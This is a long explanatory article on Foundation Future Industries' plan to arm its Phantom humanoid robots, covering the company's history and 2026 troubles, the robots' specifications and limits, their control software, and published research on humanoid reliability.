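# Foundation's plan to arm Phantom humanoid robots for the battlefield

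## Foundation and the July 2026 reports

Foundation Future Industries is a San Francisco company that makes the Phantom, a humanoid robot it offers to armies and factories. In July 2026 its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said he expected to begin testing the robot with weapons in 2027. Two Phantoms had gone to Ukraine that February for trials of supply runs and reconnaissance. By early December the company was missing payroll, and one of its three founders had sued it. This matters to the 2027 plan because a weapons programme needs money and engineers for a long time before any soldier can use the result.

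### The founders and their two markets

Pathak, Mike LeBlanc and Arjun Sethi founded Foundation in April 2024, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. Pathak studied electrical engineering but spent the previous decade in finance. His earlier company, Synapse, sat between financial apps and the banks that held their customers' deposits. It filed for bankruptcy the same month Foundation began, and by August an estimated $85 million of customers' money was missing amid disputes between Synapse and its partner banks, according to American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*. Sethi runs Tribe Capital, the venture firm that led Foundation's $11 million round.

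LeBlanc, who brought the military connection, served 14 years in the Marine Corps, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and reached the rank of major. He then co-founded Cobalt Robotics, a maker of security robots, and raised $120 million for it (Oitzman, 2025, *From combat to space*). The company's most quoted line is his statement in *March of the Machines*, a TIME magazine feature (Campbell, 2026), that there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers".

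Accounts differ on whether Foundation began with commercial or military aims. *Armed robots, new military technology backed by Washington* (Egypt Independent, 2026), a summary of The Washington Post's July article, says the project began with purely commercial motives. The Post article itself, *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026), describes Pathak looking for his next business and settling on humanlike robots with weapons. Pathak's own account is closer to Duncan's. In about early 2025 he told Asplund, in *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, that at the start he "only wanted to do defense". He hoped robots would one day build cities on other planets, and he thought the military was the best place to learn how. But when Foundation talked to the Pentagon, the first jobs it offered were maintenance and logistics. Factories have the same jobs, so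 the company decided to serve both.

In the same interview, however, Pathak also recalled touring "tons of factories" with a cofounder before he started the company, where they concluded that the robot needed two hands and two legs. His first fleet was due to go to a carmaker. So Foundation had military ambitions from the beginning, but its early customers were industrial, and the balance between the two changed over the next year. In November 2025 Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) described the Phantom MK-1, the company's first model, as designed exclusively for warfare. That goes too far, since Foundation was still leasing Phantoms to commercial customers the following July.

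### What each July report added

The first report was Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026), by Pascale Davies, published on 16 July. Pathak said he expected to begin testing weaponisation options "as early as next year", building on the pilot programmes in Ukraine, according to the Cypriot outlet Politis' summary of the interview, *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. Both headlines went further than Pathak did. One version of the Euronews headline had humanoids going to war "as early as 2027", and the Politis headline had them deploying by then. Pathak had spoken only of starting tests, which may fail or never lead to deployment.

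He also told Euronews that a humanoid makes sense only when a mission requires precision and the attacker wants to spare buildings and civilians, since a bomb is a cheaper way to cause mass destruction. He expected humanoids to work alongside drones rather than replace them. He thought a hostile AI would be more likely to use drones or nuclear weapons than to seize control of armed robots, and he worried more about people misusing widely available AI models to carry out cyberattacks or arm consumer drones.

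WIRED followed on 17 July with a report of unspecified "kinetic" systems for the robot. "Kinetic" is military shorthand for force that does physical damage. The term confirms that Foundation is moving toward arming the robot, but the weapon could be a pistol or an explosive charge.

The Washington Post published Duncan's article on Monday 20 July. It opens with Foundation, but most of it covers Pathak's allies, an increasingly vocal group of Silicon Valley founders, investors and national security experts who want the United States to build autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that choose their own targets. Duncan reported that the Pentagon was rewriting its internal policy on such weapons and that a Senate committee had rejected the strictest limits proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. He also quoted opponents, including the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who called the idea of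 robots taking human lives "morally repugnant". The article added to the Euronews piece by showing that Foundation's plan had political support. In it, Pathak argued that refusing to arm robots makes little sense when, in his view, neither China nor Russia has the same qualms.

Duncan wrote that Foundation "says" it holds a $24 million Pentagon contract and has tested its robots in Ukraine. Later retellings often omit that these are the company's claims. The Pentagon did not respond to Duncan's request for comment.

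### From the founding to December 2026

- April 2024: Pathak, LeBlanc and Sethi founded Foundation.
- June 2024: CNBC reported that the company had raised money with exaggerated claims about General Motors, including a $300 million purchase order. General Motors denied all of it, and LeBlanc confirmed the denial, according to The Next Web.
- August 2024: Pathak announced the $11 million round.
- 2025: Foundation presented the Phantom MK-1.
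- February 2026: The company sent two MK-1s to Ukraine, according to Levytska (2026), in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, who cites TIME.
- April 2026: Pathak and Eric Trump, the president's son and Foundation's chief strategy adviser, promoted the Pentagon contract on television, in an appearance that accompanies Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*.
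- May 2026: Foundation released footage of a Phantom loading a mortar.
- July 2026: Euronews, WIRED and The Washington Post published their reports.
- August 2026: The Department of Homeland Security was meeting makers of humanoid robots about patrols on the Mexican border, with any contract still a long way off, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*.
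- 30 October 2026: Foundation failed to pay its employees. Pathak had earlier borrowed $4.6 million from the company, as Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, relates from CNBC's reporting.
- 23 November 2026: The Russian technology site SecurityLab covered preparations for mass production of the successor model, the Phantom MK-2, in an article by Antipov (2026), *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов*. A day later came International Business Times UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* (2026).
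- 25 November 2026: Pathak fired LeBlanc, who had pressed him to repay the loan, according to Faisal (2026), in *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder*.
- Early December 2026: LeBlanc sued the company and Pathak, alleging wrongful termination, defamation and unpaid wages, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.
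- 7 December 2026: Foundation Future Industries announced two new directors and a search for a permanent chief financial officer.

### The terms

A humanoid robot has two arms, two legs and roughly human proportions, so it can work in places built for people. Pathak's everyday example is carrying a car bumper through a crowded factory. The job takes two hands, and he argues that a machine on legs turns faster in a tight space than one on wheels.

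Teleoperation means a person controls the machine's movements from a distance, as a hobbyist does when flying a toy drone with a handheld controller. For a robot with hands, the operator often wears a headset and holds a controller in each hand. Autonomy means the machine determines its own movements toward a goal somebody has set, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it steers around chairs. The same robot can use both, walking on its own while a person controls its hands, so whether a robot is autonomous depends on the task.

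An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. A motion-activated garden sprinkler works on the same principle, since the owner switches it on but doesn't choose what it sprays. Duncan gives the example of the Close-In Weapon System, a highly automated ship's cannon that shoots down incoming missiles. An armed robot is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. If a soldier aims and fires its gun by remote control, the robot is teleoperated, and a person has still chosen the target.

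A machine has a human in the loop if a person must approve each use of force, much as a banking app holds a payment until the customer confirms it. It has a human on the loop if it may act unless a supervising person stops it, like a car that keeps its own lane and speed while the driver sits ready to brake. A machine with a human on the loop can therefore use force while its supervisor isn't paying attention.

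In November 2025, Foundation told Electronics360 that its robots would not be autonomous and that human operators would decide whether to fire. Eight months later, Pathak described to Duncan a future in which human involvement tapers off where speed matters, such as when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives.

### Plan, demonstration, field test, fielded weapon

Much of the confusion about Phantom comes from mixing up four stages that a weapon goes through. The 2027 weapons tests are a plan, meaning something the company intends to do. So is the hope of having Phantoms on American front lines within 18 months, which The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* reported at the end of May.

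The company stages a demonstration for an audience and chooses the floor, the task and, on film, which take to show. Campbell attended one at Foundation's headquarters in late February, when an MK-1 held a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16 rifle. The May mortar footage is another. Even an honest demonstration can reveal little about how the robot would perform in mud, in the cold or with a jammed radio link.

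In a field test, potential users try the machine at a site the company does not control and find out what breaks. A fielded weapon is one that an armed force has accepted, issued to units with trained operators and used in operations.

By July 2026 the unarmed Phantom had been field-tested in Ukraine for carrying supplies and scouting, and the armed Phantom had been demonstrated. Firing a weapon in the field was still a plan, though one of Pathak's remarks may contradict this. In June he said that the American military's pilot was limited to handling weapons rather than firing them, but that weaponisation was part of the testing in Ukraine, according to a BBC report carried by Hiru News as *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*. A month later he told Euronews that tests of weaponisation options would start the next year. The two statements are consistent if in June he meant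 studying how to arm the robot, or having it handle weapons without firing them, but not if he meant live fire.

The Next Web states more directly that the units in Ukraine performed support tasks and that no humanoid robot has fired a weapon in a conflict. Pathak's June remark is too little evidence to move the armed Phantom up a stage without a date, weapon or witness for a firing trial in Ukraine. The Pentagon's $24 million does not make the robot a fielded weapon either, because the money pays for research, and no armed force had placed a production order.

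## The Phantom's body and its limits

The Phantom MK-1, the model that Foundation sent to Ukraine, is about the size of a grown man and weighs around 80 kg. *Ultimate Warrior?*, a Newsweek feature (Miller, 2025), gives its height as 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm), while Foundation's own specification page gives 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm). Someone may have misread 5.9 feet, the decimal form of 5 feet 11 inches, as 5 feet 9 inches. The 5 cm difference hardly matters, but more important figures are similarly imprecise, above all the payload (the weight the robot can carry).

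### The MK-1, part by part

Campbell describes the robot as having a jet-black steel casing and a tinted glass visor. Foundation's staff assemble it by hand from 500 parts, according to Core Memory's *This Is*, a film series whose crew spent a day in the workshop. The upper torso holds the computers, sensors and batteries, and the lower torso does the walking, according to NextGen Defense.

Engineers count a robot's joints in degrees of freedom, the separate ways its parts can turn. A human elbow has one and a shoulder has three. Foundation lists 29 for the MK-1. Humanoid.Guide's *Phantom MK1*, an entry in a specialist directory, lists 19 in the upper body. If both are right, ten remain for the legs, or five each. A leg needs six to set its foot down at any spot and any angle. A leg with five commonly lacks the sideways tilt of the ankle, which isn't needed on a factory floor but would help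 on a slope.

Each joint has an actuator, a motor with a gearbox. The gearbox converts the motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong turn that a joint such as the knee needs. Foundation uses a cycloidal gearbox, in which the motor's shaft pushes a disc with rounded lobes around the inside of a ring of pins. The disc has one lobe fewer than the ring has pins, so each turn of the motor moves the disc along by one lobe. With 20 lobes, the joint turns once for every 20 turns of the motor and has nearly 20 times the turning force. Several lobes press on the pins at once, which spreads a sudden shock that might snap a tooth in an ordinary gear.

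Foundation lists a torque, or turning force, of 119 newton-metres at the shoulder, 20 at the wrist and more than 160 in the legs. Holding 20 kg 60 cm from the shoulder takes about 118 newton-metres, so one outstretched MK-1 arm would be at its limit with that load, before counting the arm's own weight.

The joints also turn easily when pushed, and Foundation says less than one newton-metre of torque will move them. A worker who bumps into the arm can therefore shove it aside, which Humanoid.Guide lists as the robot's safety feature around people. But such a joint does not hold a load by itself, so the motor has to keep pushing and using power even when the robot is standing still with a crate in its arms.

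The Phantom can move at up to 1.7 metres a second (about 6 km/h), a brisk walking pace. It could keep up with a foot patrol but would fall behind if the patrol ran.

The MK-1 has five fingers on each hand, so it can in principle hold tools made for people. But the hands lack strength and dexterity and the robot has "no proper wrists yet", according to a BBC report that Hiru News carried in June. This seems to conflict with the wrist torque listed on Foundation's page. Perhaps the forearm has a powered joint that turns on one axis but can't bend up, down and sideways as a human wrist does.

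The MK-1 relies mostly on cameras rather than lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, according to Electronics360. The cameras sit in the helmet and cover a full circle. Robozaps' marketplace listing, *Phantom MK1*, includes six cameras, an infrared depth sensor, a motion sensor for balance and encoders that measure the angle of each joint. The listing may be unreliable, since it also gives the robot's height as 175 millimetres. Cameras are cheap and emit no laser light that an enemy could detect, but darkness, fog or mud can blind them.

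Accounts of the Phantom's battery differ. The MK-1 that the BBC's reporter saw had no battery and presumably ran from a cable. But Foundation's page shows batteries in the upper torso, and InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) lists short battery life among the faults found in field trials, which implies that the trial robots carried batteries. The simplest explanation is that the design has room for a battery and the laboratory robot was running without it. Humanoid.Guide lists the MK-1's runtime as "not specified".

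### What Foundation changed in the MK-2

Foundation presented the MK-2 on 18 November 2026, according to *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean trade paper ETNews. In its December statement, Foundation Future Industries described a 6-foot robot that weighs about 195 pounds (88 kg) and carries "a sustained 200 pounds" (91 kg). According to Antipov, Pathak says the new joint modules are about a quarter more compact and perform more than one and a half times as well, and that technicians can swap a broken one on site. Field experience, including in Ukraine, prompted much of the redesign.

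| | MK-1 | MK-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Foundation: 40 kg and 20 kg on the same page. Humanoid.Guide and Electronics360: 20 kg. Antipov: 23–27 kg. Politis: 25–30 kg | Politis, in July: about 80 kg. 이 and Antipov: 90 kg. InternetUA: 91 kg |
| Weatherproofing | Hiru News: none against dust or water | Antipov: IP67, an industrial rating for dust and water |
| Battery and runtime | Hiru News: no battery in the robot on show | Antipov: 3 kWh, four to six hours, less at full load |
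| Tolerance of falls | Politis: 12–15 G | Politis: nearly 100 G |
| Getting up after a fall | Hiru News: cannot | Hiru News: Pathak promised it in June |
| Hands and wrists | Hiru News: weak hands, no proper wrists | Hiru News: Pathak promised hands that move in far more ways, with wrists |

All the MK-2 figures come from the company. Foundation has released videos of a load test on a rig and of the robot working in water and dust, but Antipov notes that no independent test has confirmed that it can carry the maximum load in bad weather. The MK-1 figures are no better supported, and Humanoid.Guide marks its whole entry on that model "Not verified".

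The abilities outsiders have seen for themselves are more modest. The BBC's reporter watched an MK-1 walk, handle children's blocks and stay upright while Pathak pushed it. In *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, Orrall steered one with a headset for CNET, and the accompanying video shows it punching, walking and falling over. The MK-1's defects are better established than its specifications, because Foundation had no reason to invent faults in its own robot.

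### How much it can carry

The figures for the MK-2 are closer than they look. Two hundred pounds is 90.7 kg, so one writer rounded down to 90 and another up to 91. The 80 kg figure came from Pathak's July interview, four months before the presentation, and was probably an earlier target. Sacra, an investor research site, described an older plan for the MK-2 to carry only 30% more than its predecessor, which would be 26 kg on a base of 20 kg.

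The MK-1's payload is harder to establish. Foundation's page lists the basic specifications twice, and the two lists differ only in payload, with 40 kg in one and 20 kg in the other. This looks like an unfinished edit. Antipov's 23–27 kg is a conversion of 50–60 pounds, and it overlaps with Politis' 25–30 kg. Most sources from 2025 give 20 kg. The higher range appeared in the second half of 2026, when Foundation was comparing the old robot with the new one. The MK-1 may have improved in between, or the company may have measured its payload differently.

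The MK-2's 91 kg load is about four and a half times the 20 kg baseline, or three times the 30 kg one. Joints that perform one and a half times as well wouldn't account for either increase by themselves. The rest probably comes from how the robot holds the load. Antipov specifies that the MK-2 carries its 90 kg close to the body. Torque on the shoulder grows with distance, so a crate held at 25 cm strains it less than half as much as the same crate at 60 cm. The 90 kg figure therefore doesn't mean the MK-2 can lift that much at arm's length. "Sustained" is also vague, since Foundation doesn't say whether the robot was walking, or for how long.

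### Three kilowatt-hours

A three-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts six hours supplies an average of 500 watts. If it lasts four hours, the lower end of the company's range, the average is 750 watts. That power has to run the computers and cameras as well as the motors.

These numbers are plausible for a humanoid. *军用人形机器人走向战场，“终结者”来临？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet The Paper, gives a typical humanoid battery as 72 volts and 30 amp-hours, or about 2,160 watt-hours. The MK-2's battery would be nearly 40% larger. Even so, Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, told the BBC that six hours would be "very impressive" and that every company in the field struggles with runtime. Pathak had promised about six hours in June, but by November the figure had become four to six.

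A heavy load shortens the running time mainly because holding it up takes energy. Lifting takes less. Raising the robot and 91 kg of cargo up a three-metre flight of stairs needs about 1.5 watt-hours in theory, a two-thousandth of the battery. To hold a weight, a motor needs current to produce torque, and the current heats the wire. The heat grows with the square of the current, so twice the torque means four times the heat. A fully loaded MK-2 puts about twice as much weight on its legs as an empty one. If 100 of the 500 watts were heat in the leg motors, which is only a guess, doubling the torque would raise that heat to 400 watts and the total to 800, and the battery would last three and three-quarter hours.

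Rough ground also increases energy use, because the robot has to walk with its knees bent, catch itself when a stone rolls, and push against soil that gives way. Cold thickens the grease in the gearboxes and slows the chemistry in a lithium battery, so the battery delivers less of its stored energy. If cold cut the battery's capacity by a quarter, the loaded robot above would stop after less than three hours, and it would have to turn back at half that time if it needed to walk home.

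Cold affects wheeled vehicles too, but a parked vehicle uses almost no power to stay upright. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, counts endurance among the decisive advantages that wheeled machines have shown in Ukraine. Spare batteries would help the Phantom but create a new supply problem. Parakilas asks how an army would move large numbers of heavy batteries to the front and recharge the empty ones, and also warns that a bullet through a lithium battery can cause a violent fire. The robot's main battery therefore needs armour, which adds more weight.

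### Falls, water and weak wrists

A robot that falls in a factory is only a nuisance, because the floor is flat and two workers can stand it up again. Near the front, two people would have to walk into the open to recover the 88 kg machine, even though it was sent to keep people out of danger.

Foundation's fall figures are given in G, the acceleration of gravity. The average shock of a fall, in G, is the height of the drop divided by the distance over which the body stops. If the robot's chest drops one metre, a limit of 15 G means it needs almost 7 cm of give, about what a thick gym mat provides. At 100 G it needs only 1 cm, closer to a hard landing on packed earth. The momentary peak can be well above the average, so even the MK-2's figure leaves less margin than it seems to. The robot must also get up after the fall, perhaps in mud with a pack on. The films that Antipov describes cover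 lifting, water and dust.

Over time, rain corrodes or shorts a robot's electrical contacts, and dust wears down the fine surfaces of cycloidal gears. The 6 in an IP67 rating means that no dust gets in, and the 7 means that the machine survives half an hour under a metre of water. Laboratories run these tests on intact equipment in clean, still water, so the rating doesn't cover a seal worn by a winter of mud or a casing pierced by shrapnel. Sealing also traps heat because the robot can't draw in air to cool its motors, which run hottest under the heavy loads that Foundation advertises. Unless each joint module has its own seal, a technician who swaps one in the rain may let water into the robot. Humanoid.Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, an assessment based on the BBC's visit, judged the MK-1 "far from field ready".

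A robot's wrists determine how useful its hands are. A factory can present every part at the same height and angle, so a robot with stiff wrists only has to repeat one motion. Outdoors, a crate can land at any angle, and a robot that can't turn its hand at the wrist has to move its elbow, shoulder and sometimes its whole body to reach the handle, which is slow and can upset its balance. Aiming is harder still, and Pathak told the BBC that the new wrists would help the robot fire weapons. Neither Antipov's account of the November presentation nor the company's December statement gives a grip strength or wrist torque for the MK-2.

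## How the Phantom is controlled

A person wearing a headset can steer the Phantom remotely, or software trained on examples can move it. Outsiders have tried steering it remotely, but most of what they know about the software, which Foundation calls Cortex, comes from Pathak.

Both methods require the same steps. Suppose the robot must lift a crate. Cameras capture the scene, and a person or software locates the crate, sets the goal of lifting it and plans a movement. A computer turns the plan into motor commands and corrects them if the hand misses the handle or the crate is heavier than it looked.

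### Lifting a crate by remote control

In teleoperation, the robot's cameras send video to the operator's headset, and the operator watches it and plans the robot's actions. When Orrall steered the MK-1 for CNET, the headset tracked his hands and the robot mirrored his movements. He first had to calibrate the system, and tracking dots then appeared on his hands and fingers, according to Robotic Gizmos' *Phantom MK1 Humanoid Robot Teleoperated*.

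The headset measures the position of the operator's hand, and the computer converts it into joint angles for the robot's motors by a calculation called inverse kinematics. If the upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long, the elbow has to close to 60 degrees to put the hand 30 cm from the shoulder, and open to 120 degrees to put it 52 cm away. A real arm has more joints, so many combinations of angles can put the hand at the same point, and the software picks one that keeps the arm from hitting the robot's chest.

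Each motor then pushes its joint toward the target angle. A common rule makes the joint behave like a spring with a damper. The motor pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, and pushes less the faster the joint is already moving. If the spring's stiffness is 100 newton-metres per radian and the elbow is 0.1 radians (about six degrees) short, the motor applies 10 newton-metres.

A remote operator can't balance the robot, because video takes time to arrive and people take time to react. A body with its weight a metre above the ground tips faster the further it leans, and the lean can almost triple every third of a second. A controller on the robot therefore has to keep it upright automatically, even when a person directs everything else.

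During teleoperation, the operator corrects the robot's movements by sight. If the robot's hand stops two centimetres left of the handle, the operator sees the gap and moves it right. Giving the operator a sense of touch is harder. *CHAMP* (2026), a study of humanoids that walk and handle objects, describes a robot that failed to scoop popcorn because it held the scoop badly, and notes that similar failures can happen under teleoperation because the operator feels no force.

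Practice and equipment both affect how well people control a humanoid remotely. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025), people steered a humanoid through doors with a headset and joysticks. Operators with more than three months of full-time experience succeeded 80% of the time, and people with less than a day's experience 60%. In *HumDex* (2026), a system that captured the operator's finger movements without cameras succeeded in 91.7% of attempts, against 74.6% for one that tracked the hands by camera. The camera system could not do a scanning and packing task because the hands kept hiding each other. The Phantom's headset probably has the same weakness if it tracks hands by camera, as most headsets do.

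Pathak doesn't want to rely on teleoperation alone. He told Asplund that each robot would need three operators a day, one per shift, so 10,000 robots would need 30,000 operators. He wants the software to do the work and a person to step in when it makes a mistake. Foundation would then use the recording of each intervention to improve the software.

### The same crate with a learned controller

A learned controller is a neural network that converts camera images and joint readings into movements. Engineers adjust the network until its movements accomplish a task, such as lifting a crate, instead of writing rules for the task. They do this by training it to reproduce human demonstrations or through trial and error in a simulator.

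In Xue and colleagues' door-opening robot, a neural network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and combines it with the angles and speeds of the joints and a memory of the last few moments. Fifty times a second, it produces target angles for the joints, and the motors push toward them much as they do under remote control. The estimate of the scene exists only as numbers inside the network, not as a separate map with the door marked on it, so engineers have difficulty finding out why the robot reached for the wrong spot.

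The network makes corrections by adjusting its targets each time a new image arrives, which is every 20 milliseconds. A Phantom walking at top speed covers 3.4 cm in that time. Its motors should be able to keep up, since Foundation lists a response time of under 10 milliseconds.

Xue and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation. A "teacher" network first learned using the exact position of the door and handle, which no real robot has. A "student" network then learned to produce the same movements from camera images alone, and finally practised on its own, scored on little more than whether it succeeded. Simulation also works well for teaching balance. The network that keeps Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit upright has fewer than a million parameters, tiny by current standards, and trained on decades of simulated time in three or four days, according to Agility Robotics' *Training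 a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*.

### Cortex

In early 2025 Pathak described a system with two layers. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, received a request such as "bring me something healthy to eat" and wrote what he called a recipe: pick up the apple, carry it, put it on the table. An action model then worked out how to move the hand. Pathak said an open language model such as Meta's Llama could write the recipes after some extra training, but no good action model was available off the shelf, so Foundation spent most of its time on that layer.

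Sacra's company profile, *Foundation*, describes the same division of labour, while Robotic Gizmos shortened it to "uses a LLM to complete tasks". That overstates the language model's role, since Pathak said that language models can provide instructions on what to do but not on how to do it.

By June 2026 he was describing Cortex as a reasoning model and a world model working together, according to the BBC report carried by Hiru News. The reasoning model learns from examples of a specific task, interprets the goal and writes the plan. The world model predicts what will happen when the robot moves. It learns from internet videos and from the robot's own experience. The BBC's reporter saw a robot gaining this experience by pushing children's blocks to learn how far they slide and when they topple.

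Foundation's own technical explanation is *PHYSICS ENGINEERED*, a 2025 web page about a method called Deep Variational Bayes Filters. The method compresses sensor readings into a few numbers, predicts how those numbers will change, and corrects the prediction when new readings arrive. Suppose the model predicts that the crate's handle will be 50 cm away and the camera measures 54 cm. If the method gives the camera's reading three times as much weight as the prediction, the new estimate is 53 cm. The robot can use the same predictions to compare possible movements before making one.

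Predicting ahead in this way is sound, and other laboratories do it too. But Foundation's page gives no test results to support its claims of "superior generalization" and fast learning. On the same page, the company criticises imitation learning, in which a robot copies human demonstrations, and rates the method's adaptability as "None". Yet in November 2026 it launched Cortex II, whose main selling point is that it learns by watching people. Foundation may have combined the two approaches, using demonstrations for the task and a world model for the physics, or it may have changed its mind.

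Foundation's partnership with the chipmaker AMD dates from 23 July 2026, a week after the Euronews interview. Large models need fast chips, and a military robot that may lose its radio link has to carry those chips and power them from its own battery. The partnership could help with that, but it isn't evidence that Cortex works.

### Sixty demonstrations

According to Antipov, Pathak says 60 demonstrations are enough for Cortex II to learn some tasks. InternetUA reported the same number the next day and also attributed it to the company, so the two articles count as one source.

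The figure of 60 demonstrations is believable because it is an ordinary amount for this field. *Coordinating Humanoid Loco-Manipulation through Action-Conditioned Latent Foresight* (2026) tested training with 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations per task, on simulated jobs such as opening an oven and turning on a tap. With 100 demonstrations, its method succeeded 84.0% of the time and an older method succeeded 56.7% of the time. At two minutes each, a person could record 60 demonstrations in two hours.

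Foundation hasn't said how often the robot succeeds after the 60 demonstrations. In that comparison, one method failed nearly three times as often as the other with the same number of demonstrations. It also matters whether the 60 demonstrations used one crate in one room or many crates in many places, and whether the robot was then tested somewhere new. The demonstrations also follow earlier training, which in comparable systems can include hundreds of hours of video of people using their hands.

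### How humanoids perform in published trials

Some of the best recent results come from *CHAMP*, which tested a humanoid on seven real tasks that combined walking and handling objects. The robot succeeded in 64 of 70 trials (91.4%), with ten trials per task. One task was to load a washing machine by opening the door, stepping closer, putting the clothes in, and stepping back to close the door. The robot succeeded in nine of ten trials, while one older imitation method never succeeded and another succeeded once.

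Doors are a useful test for the Phantom because soldiers would want it to go through them first. They are also difficult, because the robot has to find the handle, turn it against a spring and stay balanced while the door pushes back. Xue and colleagues' robot got through real doors that had not appeared in its training 83% of the time, slightly more often than expert operators, and it was faster. It had to be trained on an enormous variety of simulated doors. When the researchers left out the variation in colour, texture and lighting, success fell from between 81% and 86% to between 5% and 20%, depending on the type of door. A controller can therefore work well on doors that look like those in its training and still fail on others.

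*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which an expert assembles the robot's behaviour from reusable steps and edits them while the robot is operating. Robert Griffin, who has doubts about humanoid soldiers, co-wrote the paper. The robot opened a push door in all 11 attempts and a pull door in all 12.

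All 23 trials took place on one night at the same laboratory door. The researchers didn't repeat the full walk through the doorway because the robot's walking was unreliable and a fall might have damaged it. Even 23 successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. When the team moved to the break-room door, which had a stiffer handle, the robot kept falling, and an expert spent nearly two hours adjusting its behaviour before it got through. That is fast for robotics, but a robot entering a defended house would not have that long.

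Results from ordinary buildings are rarer. A longer work from June with the same title, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), describes a robot that Schulze and colleagues ran in a care home and a university office building, where it opened doors and rode lifts among the people who lived and worked there. It completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other. The robot had wheels, so it did not need to balance as a legged robot does.

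Dean Fankhauser of the robot marketplace Robozaps told the BBC that today's commercial humanoids can barely pack boxes in a warehouse, let alone open a door. Laboratory robots can clearly do more than that, but it is unclear how well they would do in places where nobody has prepared the robot, the door or the lighting.

### Twenty steps at 98%

A robot that rarely fails at a single action can still fail often at whole missions. For example, a supply run might have 20 steps, such as picking up the crate, crossing a ditch and opening a gate. If the robot succeeds at each step 98% of the time and failures are independent, its chance of completing all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one run in three would fail. For nine runs in ten to succeed, the robot would have to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

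The calculation assumes that any failure ends the mission, which is too pessimistic. If the robot notices every mistake and gets one more try each time, also with a 98% chance of success, the mission's success rate rises to about 99%. Calvert and colleagues showed this kind of recovery. A person pulled the door out of their robot's hand four times and then blocked the doorway, and the robot still finished in 65 seconds.

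Some mistakes don't allow a second try, though. If half of the failures are falls or other accidents that end the run, the mission succeeds about 81% of the time even with retries. More mistakes would end the run on a battlefield, where a robot that falls in the open may be destroyed before it can get up.

Proving reliability also takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a single step works at least 98% of the time, a team would need 149 successes in a row, and it would have to repeat the test for mud, snow or darkness. Foundation has published no such trials for the Phantom.

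### Griffin, Brooks and the ten years

Griffin was a technical adviser to Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation acquired in 2024, so he knows Foundation's technology better than most outside critics. He told WIRED that it is hard to separate what humanoids can do now from what they might do one day, and that a robot soldier faces problems in every branch of robotics. He also told the BBC that soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. On a battlefield, unlike in a factory, people will deliberately try to do things the robot wasn't trained to handle.

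Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer and professor emeritus at MIT, expects humanoids to need more than a decade before they work reliably in complex, unfamiliar settings. He said a combat humanoid would first have to cope in the laboratory with many kinds of terrain, rubble on stairs and blocked doors, and that the time from a solid laboratory demonstration to initial deployment is "always at least 10 years".

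An unnamed roboticist familiar with Foundation disagreed, telling WIRED that soldiers still die entering buildings and that robots for the job are so close to feasible that it is surprising armies don't already have them.

The pace of robot learning in late 2026 is a reason to doubt Brooks's rule. In July Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingers and adapt to a different robot within hours, although it remains slow and clumsy at fiddly jobs (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*). DeepMind's earlier models mostly moved a robot's upper body at a table. In October *ThinkLocoManip* (2026) used a general-purpose language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to run a legged robot through long indoor tasks, each from a single written instruction. One task was to walk to a cabinet, open it and take out an object.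 Two years earlier, each of those steps would have been a separate research project.

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. But most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, which have flat floors and staff nearby. Taylor's (2026) *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* describes a humanoid that beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre world record time at a robot games in China, then ran into a padded wall because nobody had programmed it to stop.

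Humanoids' record with doors supports Brooks. They opened doors under supervision at the Pentagon-funded robotics contests that ended in 2015, but eleven years later Calvert and colleagues still judged walking through a doorway repeatedly too risky for their hardware.

Ten years is probably too long an estimate for jobs like carrying supplies along a known route, where a failure means losing a crate and someone can fetch the robot. Teaching the robot a new task used to be a large part of the delay, and AI has cut that from months to hours. AI has done less to shorten the wear tests, bad-weather trials and search for rare failures, which will take up more of the time for a robot that enters defended buildings. For that job Brooks's estimate is still reasonable, though "always" is too strong.

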